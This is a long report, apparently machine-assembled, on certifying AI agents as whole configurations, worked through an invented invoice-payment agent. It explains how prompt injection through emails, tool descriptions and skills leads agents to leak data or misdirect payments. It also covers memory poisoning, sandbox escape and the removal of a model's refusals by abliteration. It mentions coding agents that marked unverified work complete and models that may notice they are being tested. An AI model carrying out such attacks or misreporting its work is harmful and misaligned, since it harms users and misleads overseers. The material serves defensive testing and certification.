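# Certifying AI agents as complete configurations

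## What an agent configuration is and what existing certificates cover

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained language model works towards a goal over many steps. At each step the model chooses an action, such as looking up a record, running a program, or writing to another system like a mailbox or a bank. Companies that rely on agents often want evidence from someone other than the maker that the agent is fit for its job. This evidence is usually a certificate, which is a third party's statement that a named subject met stated requirements at a stated time.

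The "named subject" of a certificate is hard to define for an agent because an operator assembles it from several suppliers' parts, and some of those suppliers can alter their part after the agent has gone into service. Testing the model alone also provides little evidence about the agent. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent test also measures the prompt format, the model's settings and the environment in which it runs, and that a test may fail because the harness (the software that drives the model) is broken rather than because the model is weak. If they are right, a test result applies to the whole assembly, and a certificate based on that result has to name the whole assembly. "Agent configuration" here means that assembly: the model, runtime, policy, skills, tools, credentials and permissions that make up one deployed agent.

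### The seven components

The model is a stated version of the trained neural network that chooses the next step. The runtime is the software the agent runs in. It consists of the harness, which calls the model in a loop, supplies its context and passes on its tool calls, and the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can reach. The policy is the set of rules the agent must follow. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads for a kind of task. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call. A credential is the key, token or account the agent uses to prove its identity to another system, and a permission is what that system then lets the holder do.

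Other writers divide the configuration differently. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, a summary of two texts by British financial regulators, uses "harness" for the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environments around a model, which is nearly everything except the model. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* puts policy and credentials inside the runtime. A complete list matters more than the labels, because a change to any one of the seven parts can change what an agent does even if the other six stay the same.

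A harness contains assumptions about the model inside it, and a new model can make them outdated. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added resets to one of its harnesses to correct a behaviour of an earlier model. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed that behaviour, so the resets were unnecessary. They did no harm in this case, but NVIDIA warns that safety logic written into a harness also encodes assumptions that go stale as models improve.

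The runtime also affects how well an agent performs. NVIDIA reports that its researchers reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and presents the result as evidence of how much the harness layer contributes. NVIDIA makes its own runtime, OpenShell, so it has a stake in that reading. Firms with less of a stake, which were testing advanced models for cyber defence, similarly told the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, that the value they got depended less on which model they used than on the governance, tooling and controls around it.

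Where a policy rule is enforced can matter as much as its wording. Suppose users may see only the records they have clearance for. An operator can write this rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. But the agent will then hand over more records as soon as someone talks it into doing so, according to guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. The operator can instead have the database filter the records by the user's existing rights before any reach the model. Only the database filter still holds when the model misbehaves. NVIDIA calls the first kind of rule a behavioural control, which guides what an agent tries, and the second an infrastructure control, which limits what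 it can do.

A skill gives an agent a procedure to follow, whereas a tool lets it take an action. For example, a customer-service agent with a refund tool may pass hard cases to a human. Once someone adds a skill that sets out when to grant refunds, the agent may grant them itself with the same tool. Changing a tool's description can also change the agent's behavior, even if the tool's code stays the same, because the model decides when to call the tool by reading that plain-language description.

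An agent's credentials can change in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that operators of its hosted agent service can keep keys in a vault, and that when an operator replaces a key, running sessions use the new one on their next call. This is sensible because keys need regular replacement, but if the new key belongs to an account with more permissions, the agent gains authority without any edit to its definition.

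### Drafting an email and sending one

Permissions are the component that a test of the model misses altogether. For example, two assistants might have the same model and the same instructions for writing email, but one saves its emails as drafts for a person to check and the other sends them. Both will make the same mistakes at the same rate. If an email gives the wrong price, the person checking the draft can quickly correct it, whereas the assistant that sends its own email will already have offered that price to a customer.

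It takes some care to tell the two assistants apart, because one that its owner thinks of as draft-only may well hold a credential that can send. Applications request access to Gmail through "scopes", each of which covers a set of permissions. The table in Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference* shows that the scope for reading and writing drafts also permits sending, and Google's own documentation for mail add-ons describes a single scope that covers both managing drafts and sending. The assistant may then be unable to send only because the harness has no "send" tool, or merely be told not to by a sentence in the prompt. Google's general advice to choose the narrowest scope that will do is good, but it doesn't help here, because the scope in Nylas' table that permits drafts already permits sending.

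This assistant's permissions allow more than drafting, though an examiner who read only its list of tools would classify it as draft-only. If the agent can also run its own code and access the raw key, it can use those permissions without going through the listed tools, so it is not draft-only.

### An invoice agent and six changes to it

We can compare certification schemes on equal terms by applying them to the same invented example. A mid-sized company runs an agent that reads emailed invoices, checks each against the company's ledger of orders and past payments, and drafts a payment. A clerk looks at the draft and releases the payment. Large invoices go to a manager first.

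A certificate for this agent would refer to a manifest, the list of a configuration's components and their versions. Something close to a manifest already exists in commercial products. Anthropic's *Define your agent* defines an agent as a "reusable, versioned configuration" that bundles the model, system prompt, tools, skills and connections to outside tool servers. Each update raises the version number, and a session can either take the latest version or stay pinned to a stated one, according to the documentation of a client library on docs.rs. The vault with the keys lies outside that bundle, though, and Anthropic treats the environment in which the agent runs as a separate resource. The version number can therefore stand still while the agent's reach grows. The invoice agent's manifest has to be wider:

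| Component | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's model, version 4.1 |
| Runtime | Harness 2.3, in a sandbox that allows connections to the mailbox, the ledger, the payment system and one outside tool server |
| Policy | Enforced by software: invoices above £10,000 go to a manager. Written in the system prompt: draft a payment only if the invoice matches an order |
| Skill | Invoice matching, version 1.2 |
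| Tools | Mailbox reader, ledger lookup, payment drafting, and a company-register lookup on the outside server |
| Credential | One service account, with its key in a vault |
| Permissions | Read the mailbox and the ledger; create payment drafts. Only staff accounts can release a payment |

Six changes then happen to it, one at a time:

1. The provider moves the agent to a new version of the model.
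2. A runtime update opens outbound network access, so that the agent can reach any address on the internet.
3. The company adds a skill for handling disputes with suppliers.
4. The firm behind the outside tool server rewrites the description of its company-register tool.
5. An administrator of the payment system widens what the agent's credential allows: it can now release payments as well as draft them.
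6. The finance department raises the amount above which invoices go to a manager, from £10,000 to £25,000.

These changes differ in who makes them and who notices. Outside firms make changes 1 and 4, and the company may learn of them late or never. The runtime's supplier may ship change 2 along with a dozen routine fixes. Change 5 happens in the payment system, and can happen without anyone on the team that runs the agent editing a file. Change 3 looks like a small addition, but skills that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Change 6 is a business decision about a single number, and whether a certifier needs to review it depends on what the certificate was for.

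### Certification, accreditation, audit and attestation

People use these four words loosely, and vendors have some incentive to do so. In an audit, somebody compares evidence with requirements. The evidence need not be technical. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on computer security, lists inspecting documents, interviewing people and auditing test plans and results as examples in *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025). It lets vendors either assess themselves or go to an approved test facility. In certification, an independent body decides, based on an audit or a test, that the requirements are met, and issues a certificate that others may rely on.

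Accreditation covers the examiner and does not extend to the products it examines. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells assessments, certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* advertises that three accreditation bodies (ANAB, RvA and UKAS) have accredited BSI for that work. Similarly, the security firm NCC Group (2025) announced that it was one of three accredited laboratories at the launch of the NCSC's testing scheme. A buyer learns something about NCC Group from this, but nothing yet about any gateway or agent it later examines.

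In this report, as in computer security, an attestation is signed evidence, produced by software or hardware, of what is running or what was done. Assessors sometimes also use the word for a document they sign. A security chip can attest that a machine started with a particular version of its software. For the invoice agent, an attestation might show that harness 2.3 was running at 10:04 on a Tuesday, but it could not show that harness 2.3 is fit to handle invoices. A certifier makes that sort of judgement, which helps a customer only if the customer is dealing with harness 2.3, and an attestation can provide evidence of that.

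### What existing certificates take as their subject

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for governing its AI. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* distinguishes this from evidence about any one product. The company in the example could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before and after all six changes. An auditor might reasonably ask whether the company has and follows a procedure for reviewing such changes, and a company with a good procedure is more likely to catch change 5. But a supplier still could not tell from the certificate whether the agent can release payments today.

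BSI's newer assessment of language-model applications, announced on 14 October 2026, comes closer because it tests the finished application. The results therefore reflect the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval system and guardrails as well as the underlying model. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, agree with the facts supplied, fit the context or are toxic, and how good the summaries are. It announced the assessment together with schemes for high-risk biometric systems and for the management of risk in a single product.

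These are all qualities of text. The applications that Biometric Update lists (chatbots, summarisers and systems that answer from a company's documents) mostly produce text for a person to read. Such tests could show that the invoice agent reads the amount and the supplier's name correctly, but they would give the same result before and after change 5, since releasing a payment does not alter how well the agent reads. The customer also gets an evaluation, with strengths and points to improve, rather than a certificate. The product-risk scheme does end in a certificate, which refers to two published risk-management frameworks, and its assessors look at how well the developer identifies and controls risks.

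BSI cites a survey to argue for outside assessment. In it, 67 percent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI sells validation, so the figure deserves some caution. It also doesn't show what the leaders think a validator examines.

A third kind of subject is a product that controls agents. FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells a gateway that sits between agents and a firm's systems. When an agent attempts an action, the gateway checks the agent's identity, the firm's policy and the firm's lists of approved models and tools, and blocks whatever falls outside them. NCC Group assessed version 26.2 under the NCSC's scheme, and FIOR announced the outcome on 16 November 2026. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the assessment covered 72 claims, a figure that comes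 from FIOR. The assessors found none unmet. Their one doubt was that FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities can securely install, use and maintain the product.

The scheme tests whether a product can protect itself against common attacks, not whether the gateway stops misbehaving agents. Its claims cover whether the developer documents and tests third-party components, stores credentials securely, delivers updates over trusted channels and keeps logs intact. NCSC explicitly excludes how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise", and directs buyers to other services for that. Products that complete the assessment may carry the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed", which is not a certificate.

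The assessment was still useful to buyers. FIOR told Biometric Update that no information leaves the customer's premises, but the assessment report documents outbound connections to a control service that FIOR hosts. The report does not specify what those connections carry, so the two accounts may not conflict, but buyers now know to ask. The assessment also has the clearest rule on change of those considered so far. Its findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need reassessment. If the invoice agent ran behind this gateway, the assessment would no longer apply after a gateway update, but it would still apply after any of the six changes. The gateway would enforce the £25,000 limit just as it would the £10,000 one. The company is responsible for deciding whether the higher limit is wise and whether the payment tool should be on the agent's approved list at all.

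The gateway's terminology can also be misleading. The gateway gives each agent an X.509 certificate tied to the hardware it runs on. This certificate is a digital identity document, which this report calls a credential. It helps to establish which agent is calling and implies no judgement about the agent's conduct.

The remaining subject for certification is the agent itself. AIUC-1 is a commercial certificate for individual agents, and others exist as drafts or research proposals. Any such certificate has to specify which of the seven components it covers and what happens when one changes. NVIDIA similarly asks that security claims in general state exactly which paths they cover, what they assume and what they exclude.

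### Prompt injection and the combination of three capabilities

Prompt injection shows better than any other attack why the components need examining together. The attack hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a tool's reply. If a company's agent processes an emailed invoice that contains hidden instructions, the model may follow them, because language models follow instructions they find in text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the operator's instructions and the outsider's document end up in one sequence, and the model has no reliable way to weigh them by where they came from. Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted content.

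Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which attackers directly persuade a model to do something embarrassing. A developer who confuses the two may conclude that prompt injection is the model vendor's problem. Prompt injection usually harms the agent's own user. Willison's example is an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them.

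How much damage such an email can do depends on the agent's other capabilities. Willison names three that one agent should not combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. With all three, an attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. Even a request to load an image from a web address can send data out, because the address can contain the stolen text.

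This has happened, or researchers have shown that it could, in many products. Willison lists more than a dozen from 2023 to 2025, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a later case, in which the security firm PromptArmor showed that a web page with instructions in tiny type could get Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and code from a user's workspace and use its browser to send them to a malicious site.

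Almost all the vendors in the earlier cases fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. They changed a tool or the runtime and left the model as easy to trick as before, which supports the view that safety here is a property of the configuration. However, a vendor can close a channel only in a product it controls. Users increasingly connect tools from different sources through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tool servers to agents, so only the user sees the whole combination. In one case, a single tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub provided all three capabilities: it could read public posts by strangers, read private code, and publish changes.

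Willison distrusts filters meant to recognise malicious instructions. A product that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because an attacker can rephrase and try again. He was writing in 2025, and filters and models have changed since, but the guidance that Help Net Security reported in 2026 still locates the risk in the same three capabilities and still recommends keeping them apart. The guidance also recommends denying every tool call unless a rule allows it, a check that works even when an attack has already misled the model.

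The invoice agent starts with two of the three capabilities in full, since it reads the ledger and anyone who knows its address can email it. Its ability to send data out is limited. The sandbox lets it reach four systems, of which only the company-register server belongs to an outsider, and a careful manifest would also specify what a query to that server may contain. Change 2 removes this limit, so the agent has all three capabilities in full, even though its model, skills, tools and policy are exactly those that a certifier approved. Change 4 gives outsiders a second way to put text in front of the model, because an outsider wrote the new tool description and the model reads it.

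Willison's three capabilities describe data theft, but an agent that handles payments could also be tricked into sending money to an attacker. A forged invoice with hidden instructions might get the agent to put the attacker's account number into a payment draft. This does not require access to the open internet, because the payment itself transfers the money. Under the original manifest, the clerk has a chance to notice the wrong account before releasing the payment. After change 5, the agent can release it without the clerk.

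## Attack tests on one agent under three levels of protection

A tester has to attack the assembled invoice agent and see what changes to learn whether a forged invoice would get past it. Roy Belio of Red Hat, a software company, published such a test in May 2026 in *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*. He tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reads files, runs commands and browses the web. He wrote 15 probes, each a set of related attacks, in six categories, and sent the agent 91 adversarial prompts at each of three levels of protection, using the same model throughout.

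Red Hat sells OpenShift, the platform on which the agent ran, and the article recommends several Red Hat products. This is a reason for caution where Belio credits the platform's controls. He also reports that two categories of attack got through at every level of protection, a finding that a vendor has little reason to invent.

### A model that never refuses

To measure the platform alone, Belio first needed a model that would cooperate with the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated with a quarter to a third of the tool-misuse prompts, and Qwen3-80B with 83% of one group of command-injection prompts. With any of these models, an attack could have failed either because the platform blocked it or because the model refused.

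He settled on a version of Qwen3.5 whose refusals other developers had removed by abliteration. In this technique, developers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, record its internal activations, and take the average difference between the two sets as the direction associated with refusing. They then alter the model's weights so that it can no longer produce activations along that direction. Abliterated models tend to reason worse and make more things up, but they attempt any instruction they read.

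The results therefore show what the other components still prevent if an attacker has complete control of the model. This is useful for assessing the invoice agent, whose provider may replace the model (change 1). But the results don't measure how often an attack would take control of the model the company uses. Belio also sent his prompts directly to the agent, as a user would, whereas someone attacking the invoice agent would have to get the text in by email or through the outside tool server.

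### What the runtime stopped

At level 0 the agent had full access to its tools and no sandbox. Its tools ran in the same container as 22 sensitive settings, including keys and tokens. At level 1 Belio moved tool execution to a separate container without those secrets, and added network rules meant to limit that container to the platform's own DNS service. At level 2 he added a classifier, a small model that screens incoming text for signs of prompt injection before the main model reads it. He reports success rates by category, with a range where the probes in a category differed, but no overall rate for each level.

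| Attack category | Level 0: no controls | Level 1: sandbox and network rules | Level 2: classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the platform's cluster of machines | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguising instructions by encoding them | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Poisoning memory or configuration files | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

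Separating the tools from the secrets had the clearest effect, because the model cannot leak a key that its tools cannot reach, even if it complies with an attacker's request. The network rules blocked connections to the cluster's control interface, which ended the attempts to take over the cluster.

The classifier's contribution is harder to judge. Red Hat credits it with stopping encoded instructions, but most of the drop in their success rate came at level 1, before Belio had switched the classifier on. The classifier also let through a plain request to read a system file and post it to an outside server. Its makers trained it on the typical wording of injection attacks, so it cannot determine whether an ordinary-looking request is appropriate.

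Attacks that plant text in the agent's memory or configuration files to influence later sessions worked at every level of protection. The agent writes to those files as part of its normal work and needs no network connection to do so. The malicious request also looks like any other request to remember something. Misuse of legitimate tools continued too. The invoice agent needs its most dangerous tool to do its job, so neither this sandbox nor this classifier could replace the clerk.

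The percentages are based on small numbers of prompts. With 91 prompts spread over 15 probes, each probe has about six, and the rates for one memory probe (67%, 17% and 33%) are consistent with four, one and two successes out of six. The apparent rise from level 1 to level 2 may therefore reflect a single prompt.

The 0% scores also need careful interpretation, because the credential probes scored 0% at level 1 while a route for stealing data was open. Working by hand, Belio got a file's contents out of the sandbox through name look-ups, which his network rules allowed to any destination. The obvious fix, allowing look-ups only to the address of the platform's own service, didn't work because the platform translates addresses before it applies the rule. He had to identify the service by its label instead.

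Another protection was accidental. The sandbox container ran with settings that security guidance treats as a complete compromise, yet all eight routes that Belio tried for gaining administrator rights failed because of how the remote-login program starts its sessions. "Nobody designed it this way", he writes. A routine runtime update could remove this kind of protection, which no manifest would list. Belio doesn't explain how escape prompts could still succeed 38% of the time at this level if all eight routes were closed. Perhaps his detectors counted what the agent attempted or reported, in which case the rate is weak evidence of actual escapes.

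### The same model in different harnesses

Belio changed the protection around one model. Other researchers have run one model in several harnesses, or several models in one harness. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns against comparisons that change the model and the harness at once, because they cannot isolate the harness's effect.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 attack scenarios in simulated workplaces for *ClawSafety*, placing the malicious instructions in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the harmful action in 40.0% of cases in the OpenClaw harness, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. With this many cases, chance alone could produce the 8.6-point gap between the highest and lowest rates, so this is weak evidence that the harness affects the rate. The choice of model mattered more. Within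 OpenClaw, the rates ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1.

The way Wei and colleagues counted successful attacks helps explain NemoClaw's seemingly odd result. NemoClaw is OpenClaw inside an NVIDIA sandbox that limits access to files and network connections. They also counted an attack as successful if the attacker's values ended up in a document the user had asked for, which a sandbox does not prevent. A wrong account number in a payment draft is the same kind of failure.

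Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, found much larger differences between harnesses. They generated attacks automatically, kept 330 for a benchmark, and ran them on seven harnesses with up to four models each. In 150 of the cases the agent starts clean, and the attack tries to plant instructions in its memory, configuration or skills. These are the success rates in three of the harnesses, in percent:

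| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 81.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 63.3 |
| SeClaw | 9.3 | 6.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

ZeroClaw, a harness designed for security, cuts the rate for GPT-5.4 from 64.7% to 11.3%, but it helps far less with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a certifier had tested ZeroClaw with GPT-5.4 and then let the operator switch to DeepSeek under the same certificate, the actual rate would have been more than five times the certified rate. So a certifier cannot score the harness and the model separately and then combine the scores.

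SeClaw's attack success rates were low, but with GPT-5.4 it completed 39.3% of the legitimate tasks in these cases, compared with 76.0% for OpenClaw. An attack rate should be reported with a completion rate because an agent that does little is hard to misuse. Li and colleagues also kept attacks that had worked in a trial run, by default with OpenClaw and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the benchmark over-represents attacks that work against that pair. Its rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

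They also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, an older benchmark for prompt injection, where no more than 1% of attacks succeeded. The newer attacks succeeded against the same two models more than 60% of the time in OpenClaw, so an attack success rate on a certificate means very little without the name and date of the test.

A harness can also affect safety when nobody is attacking. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, wrote 210 ordinary tasks, each with tools and records that the agent may use and plausible ones that it may not. Their framework, HarnessAudit, records every tool call, record access and message in a log that the agent cannot see or alter, then checks the log against the rules after the run. They tested ten configurations, including three models that ran both in OpenClaw and in their maker's harness. On a scale where 1 means no violations,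 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 in OpenClaw and 0.43 in Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 and 0.53. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenClaw, with 0.53 compared with 0.34 in Codex. It finished more tasks in Codex but took many more actions, which gave it more chances to break a rule.

In most violations, the agent used a sensible tool on the wrong record. A tester who read only the final answers would miss these violations, since an agent can look up the wrong supplier's payments and still draft the right amount. The overall scores combine compliance, task completion, validity of actions and stability under disturbance. The best score is low whichever reported figure is used. The paper's text gives 0.32, but its results table and formula both give 0.41, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

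### Changes to tools, skills and permissions

Change 4, the rewritten tool description, could also be an attack. *MCPTox* (2025) tested malicious descriptions with tools from more than 45 real servers, and the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The models it tested are now old, but its finding about method should last longer. Hidden instructions from a benchmark that puts them in retrieved content were a poor test when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions, so testers need separate attacks for each place where text can enter.

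*MCPSecBench* (2025) includes an attack called a rug pull, in which a tool server behaves well until the user approves it and then changes its tool. The attack succeeded between 73.3% and 93.3% of the time in the three applications tested. It is the malicious version of change 4, and testing the original description more thoroughly would not have prevented it.

Much of the risk from a skill depends on whether it contains code. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) kept OpenClaw fixed and tested four models with malicious skills installed. Skills with an executable script led to the harmful action at least 77% of the time on every model. Text-only skills did so 3.3% of the time on Claude Opus. A manifest that records "dispute handling, version 1.0" for change 3 should therefore also record whether the skill includes a script.

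In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Ting Liu (2026) varied the permissions of a DeepSeek model on 24 AgentDojo tasks. The model reached four of the attacker's goals when it called the tools directly. When either of two controllers checked each call against explicit grants, none of the attacker's calls got through. Liu built both controllers and reports their limits. Strict grants refused some legitimate variations in how the model did its task. Checking each call also cannot inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an allowed destination. For the invoice agent, that would be ledger data inside a query to the company register.

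Dividing the permissions between two agents can also help. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), the division cut successful attacks from 649 to 2. The researchers had chosen those 649 because they succeeded against the undivided agent, so the starting rate was 100% by definition. The remaining 0.31% is the success rate of attacks that weren't designed for the divided agent, and an attacker who knew about the division would write new ones.

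### A test procedure for a whole configuration

These experiments suggest how a certifier could test the invoice agent, starting by freezing the manifest. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) fixes the planned runs, their settings and their order before testing begins, and its software refuses to run anything whose content has since changed. Interrupted runs stay in the record, so nobody can secretly repeat a run that was going badly. The frozen record should also include the starting contents of the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system, because El Filali and Bedar count the initial state of the environment as part of an agent's input.

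The tester then lists everything the model reads, with the people who can write to it:

| What the model reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Invoice emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Ledger records | Staff, and suppliers whose wording staff copy into a record |
| Description of the company-register tool | The firm behind the tool server |
| Replies from the company register | That firm, and any company that files an entry |
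| Invoice-matching skill | Whoever maintains the skill |
| System prompt | The team that runs the agent |

Every row gets its own attacks, including rows that only insiders can reach, since an outsider may take over an insider's account. Some attacks should run over several steps. In *AgentHazard* (2026), attack success in OpenClaw rose from 29.93% in the first round to 68.08% in the third. Each attack also needs repeating, because one that fails the first time may succeed the next time against the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends this. Repetition raised the average success rate in its tests from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

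Controls show whether the test works. The tester should give the agent the same invoice without the hidden instruction and check that it produces a correct draft, because otherwise a broken agent would pass. The tester should also run the attack on a copy with the protection switched off, to confirm that the attack can succeed. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes two false results that such checks would catch. In one, every agent ignored a forged record because its format was wrong. In the other, a check for leftover data passed because the agents' tool had rejected the request for it.

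Testers should judge each attack by records from systems outside the agent. For the invoice agent, these are the payment system's record of drafts and releases, the mailbox's sent folder and the sandbox's network log, each compared before and after the run. The agent's own report is poor evidence even without an attacker. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 real sessions of coding agents and found that 186 of the 322 items that agents marked complete after editing had not been verified between the edit and the mark. When an attack fails, the tester also needs to know why. Liu counts an attack as prevented only if the harmful effect is absent and a control's response, such as a denial, accounts for its absence. Without the second condition, a tester could credit the system with stopping an action that the model never attempted.

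The record should also state who or what answered the agent's requests. If a script approves every draft, the test doesn't measure whether the clerk would notice a wrong account number.

Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security company Pillar Security, advises in SC Media that teams repeat the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions materially change. The list of inputs helps the tester decide which tests are relevant. After change 4, the tester repeats the attacks that go through the tool server. After change 5, the inputs are the same, but the tester has to repeat the invoice attacks and check for released payments as well as drafts.

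### What a clean result proves

If each of *n* attacks independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When all of them do fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would give this result only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. The bound is therefore about 3.3% after 91 trials with no successful attack, and 0.06% after 5,000. The same calculation applies to AIUC's adversarial simulations.

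At a success rate of 3.3% per email, an attacker needs only 21 emails for an even chance of at least one success. At 0.06%, the attacker needs about 1,150, which is not many for someone who sends them automatically.

Each of Red Hat's zeros covers only part of the 91 prompts, so the upper bound on the success rate is much higher than 3.3%. For a probe with six prompts and no successes, the exact upper bound is 39%. The prompts within a probe also resemble each other. If they tend to succeed or fail together, a test with 15 probes is closer to 15 independent trials than 91, and no successes across all 15 probes would give an upper bound of about 18%.

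Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates which claims a clean result can support. 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at the usual 95% level. For rarer failures, Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower one. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

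### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future attacks resemble a random draw from those tested, but attackers choose which attacks to use. If 999 of 1,000 ways of wording a malicious invoice never work and one always does, a tester who picks 91 at random has a 91% chance of missing the one that works. The bound of 3.3% would then be correct, since the average success rate over all wordings is 0.1%, but it would be of no use to the company, because an attacker who finds the right wording succeeds every time.

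Attackers do look for ways around defences. CAISI helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more generally that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. In Red Hat's test, an attacker whose encoded instructions failed at level 2 could have asked in plain words instead.

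One answer is to use skilled testers who adapt in the same way. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If such a campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as the system passing about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, assuming each prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing an unsafe system. However, those two percentages are hard to know. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its failure provides no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

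*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who leaves the system alone until it is certified, so even the best testers cannot observe the attack beforehand. Let *H* be the number of unmonitored tasks after certification, *v* the rate of violations under attack, *p* the rate without an attack, and *c* the chance that an unattacked system gets certified. The attacker can cause at least *H*(*v* − *p*)*c* additional violations on average. For 1,000 invoices, with *v* = 0.5, *p* = 0 and *c* = 0.95, that is 475. The formula doesn't include the number of trials before certification, so a longer test reduces the damage only if it lowers *c*.

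Singh tried this on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo and estimated 1.98 additional violations per four tasks after certification. Someone who controls a single input can produce this pattern without any deception by the model. For example, the firm behind the company-register server could serve an accurate description until the invoice agent is certified and then rewrite it. A model that notices it is being tested could also produce the same pattern.

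Singh's result depends on the certificate being irrevocable and on nobody checking later outcomes. When Singh added a live monitor that could revoke the agent's permission to operate, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Part of this drop came from the agent doing less work, because revocation also stops legitimate tasks.

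## Testing for conflicts between policy, skills, tools and permissions

An agent can break its rules without being attacked, because its components may give it conflicting instructions. The operator writes the policy, a supplier writes a skill, an administrator sets a permission, and often nobody compares the three. Attack tests are a poor way to find these conflicts, since every text involved is legitimate and each component works as intended.

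### Four conflicts in the invoice agent

The invoice agent's system prompt tells it to draft a payment only if the invoice matches an order. Suppose a clerk asks it to pay a supplier today and promises that the order will follow. The request conflicts with the policy, and the agent can comply, refuse or ask someone.

Change 3, the new skill for disputes, could cause two more conflicts. If the skill recommends settling small disputes with a part payment, it conflicts with the policy, because a part payment doesn't match any order. It may also conflict with the invoice-matching skill. When an invoice is £200 too high, the matching skill might tell the agent to stop and report the difference, while the dispute skill tells it to draft a payment for the undisputed amount.

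Change 5 gives the agent permission to release payments, which the company's rules reserve for staff. This conflict can exist for months without causing a bad payment, and it is easy to miss because the manifest records the rule only as a permission. Once an administrator widens that permission, no written rule remains for it to contradict. The company should therefore also write the rule into the policy.

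### The right outcome by the wrong process

An agent that skips a required step, such as checking whether an invoice has already been paid, can still produce a correct draft, as can one that consults the wrong record. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents reach the right result without following the required steps. It uses 120 simulated customer-service tasks, 20 in each of six fields: banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits.

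In one task, a customer reports a bank error orally. Under a US rule, Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation of such a report must tell the customer so and give an address to send it to. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one of them gave the customer this notice.

Yu and colleagues score each run on outcome and process. The outcome check compares the final business records with what the customer wanted. The process check has two parts, and a run must pass both. First, a program checks the order of events, the use of tools and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. Then a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the record of the run against a list of items, such as whether the agent made misleading promises. The run fails if it fails any item, regardless of severity.

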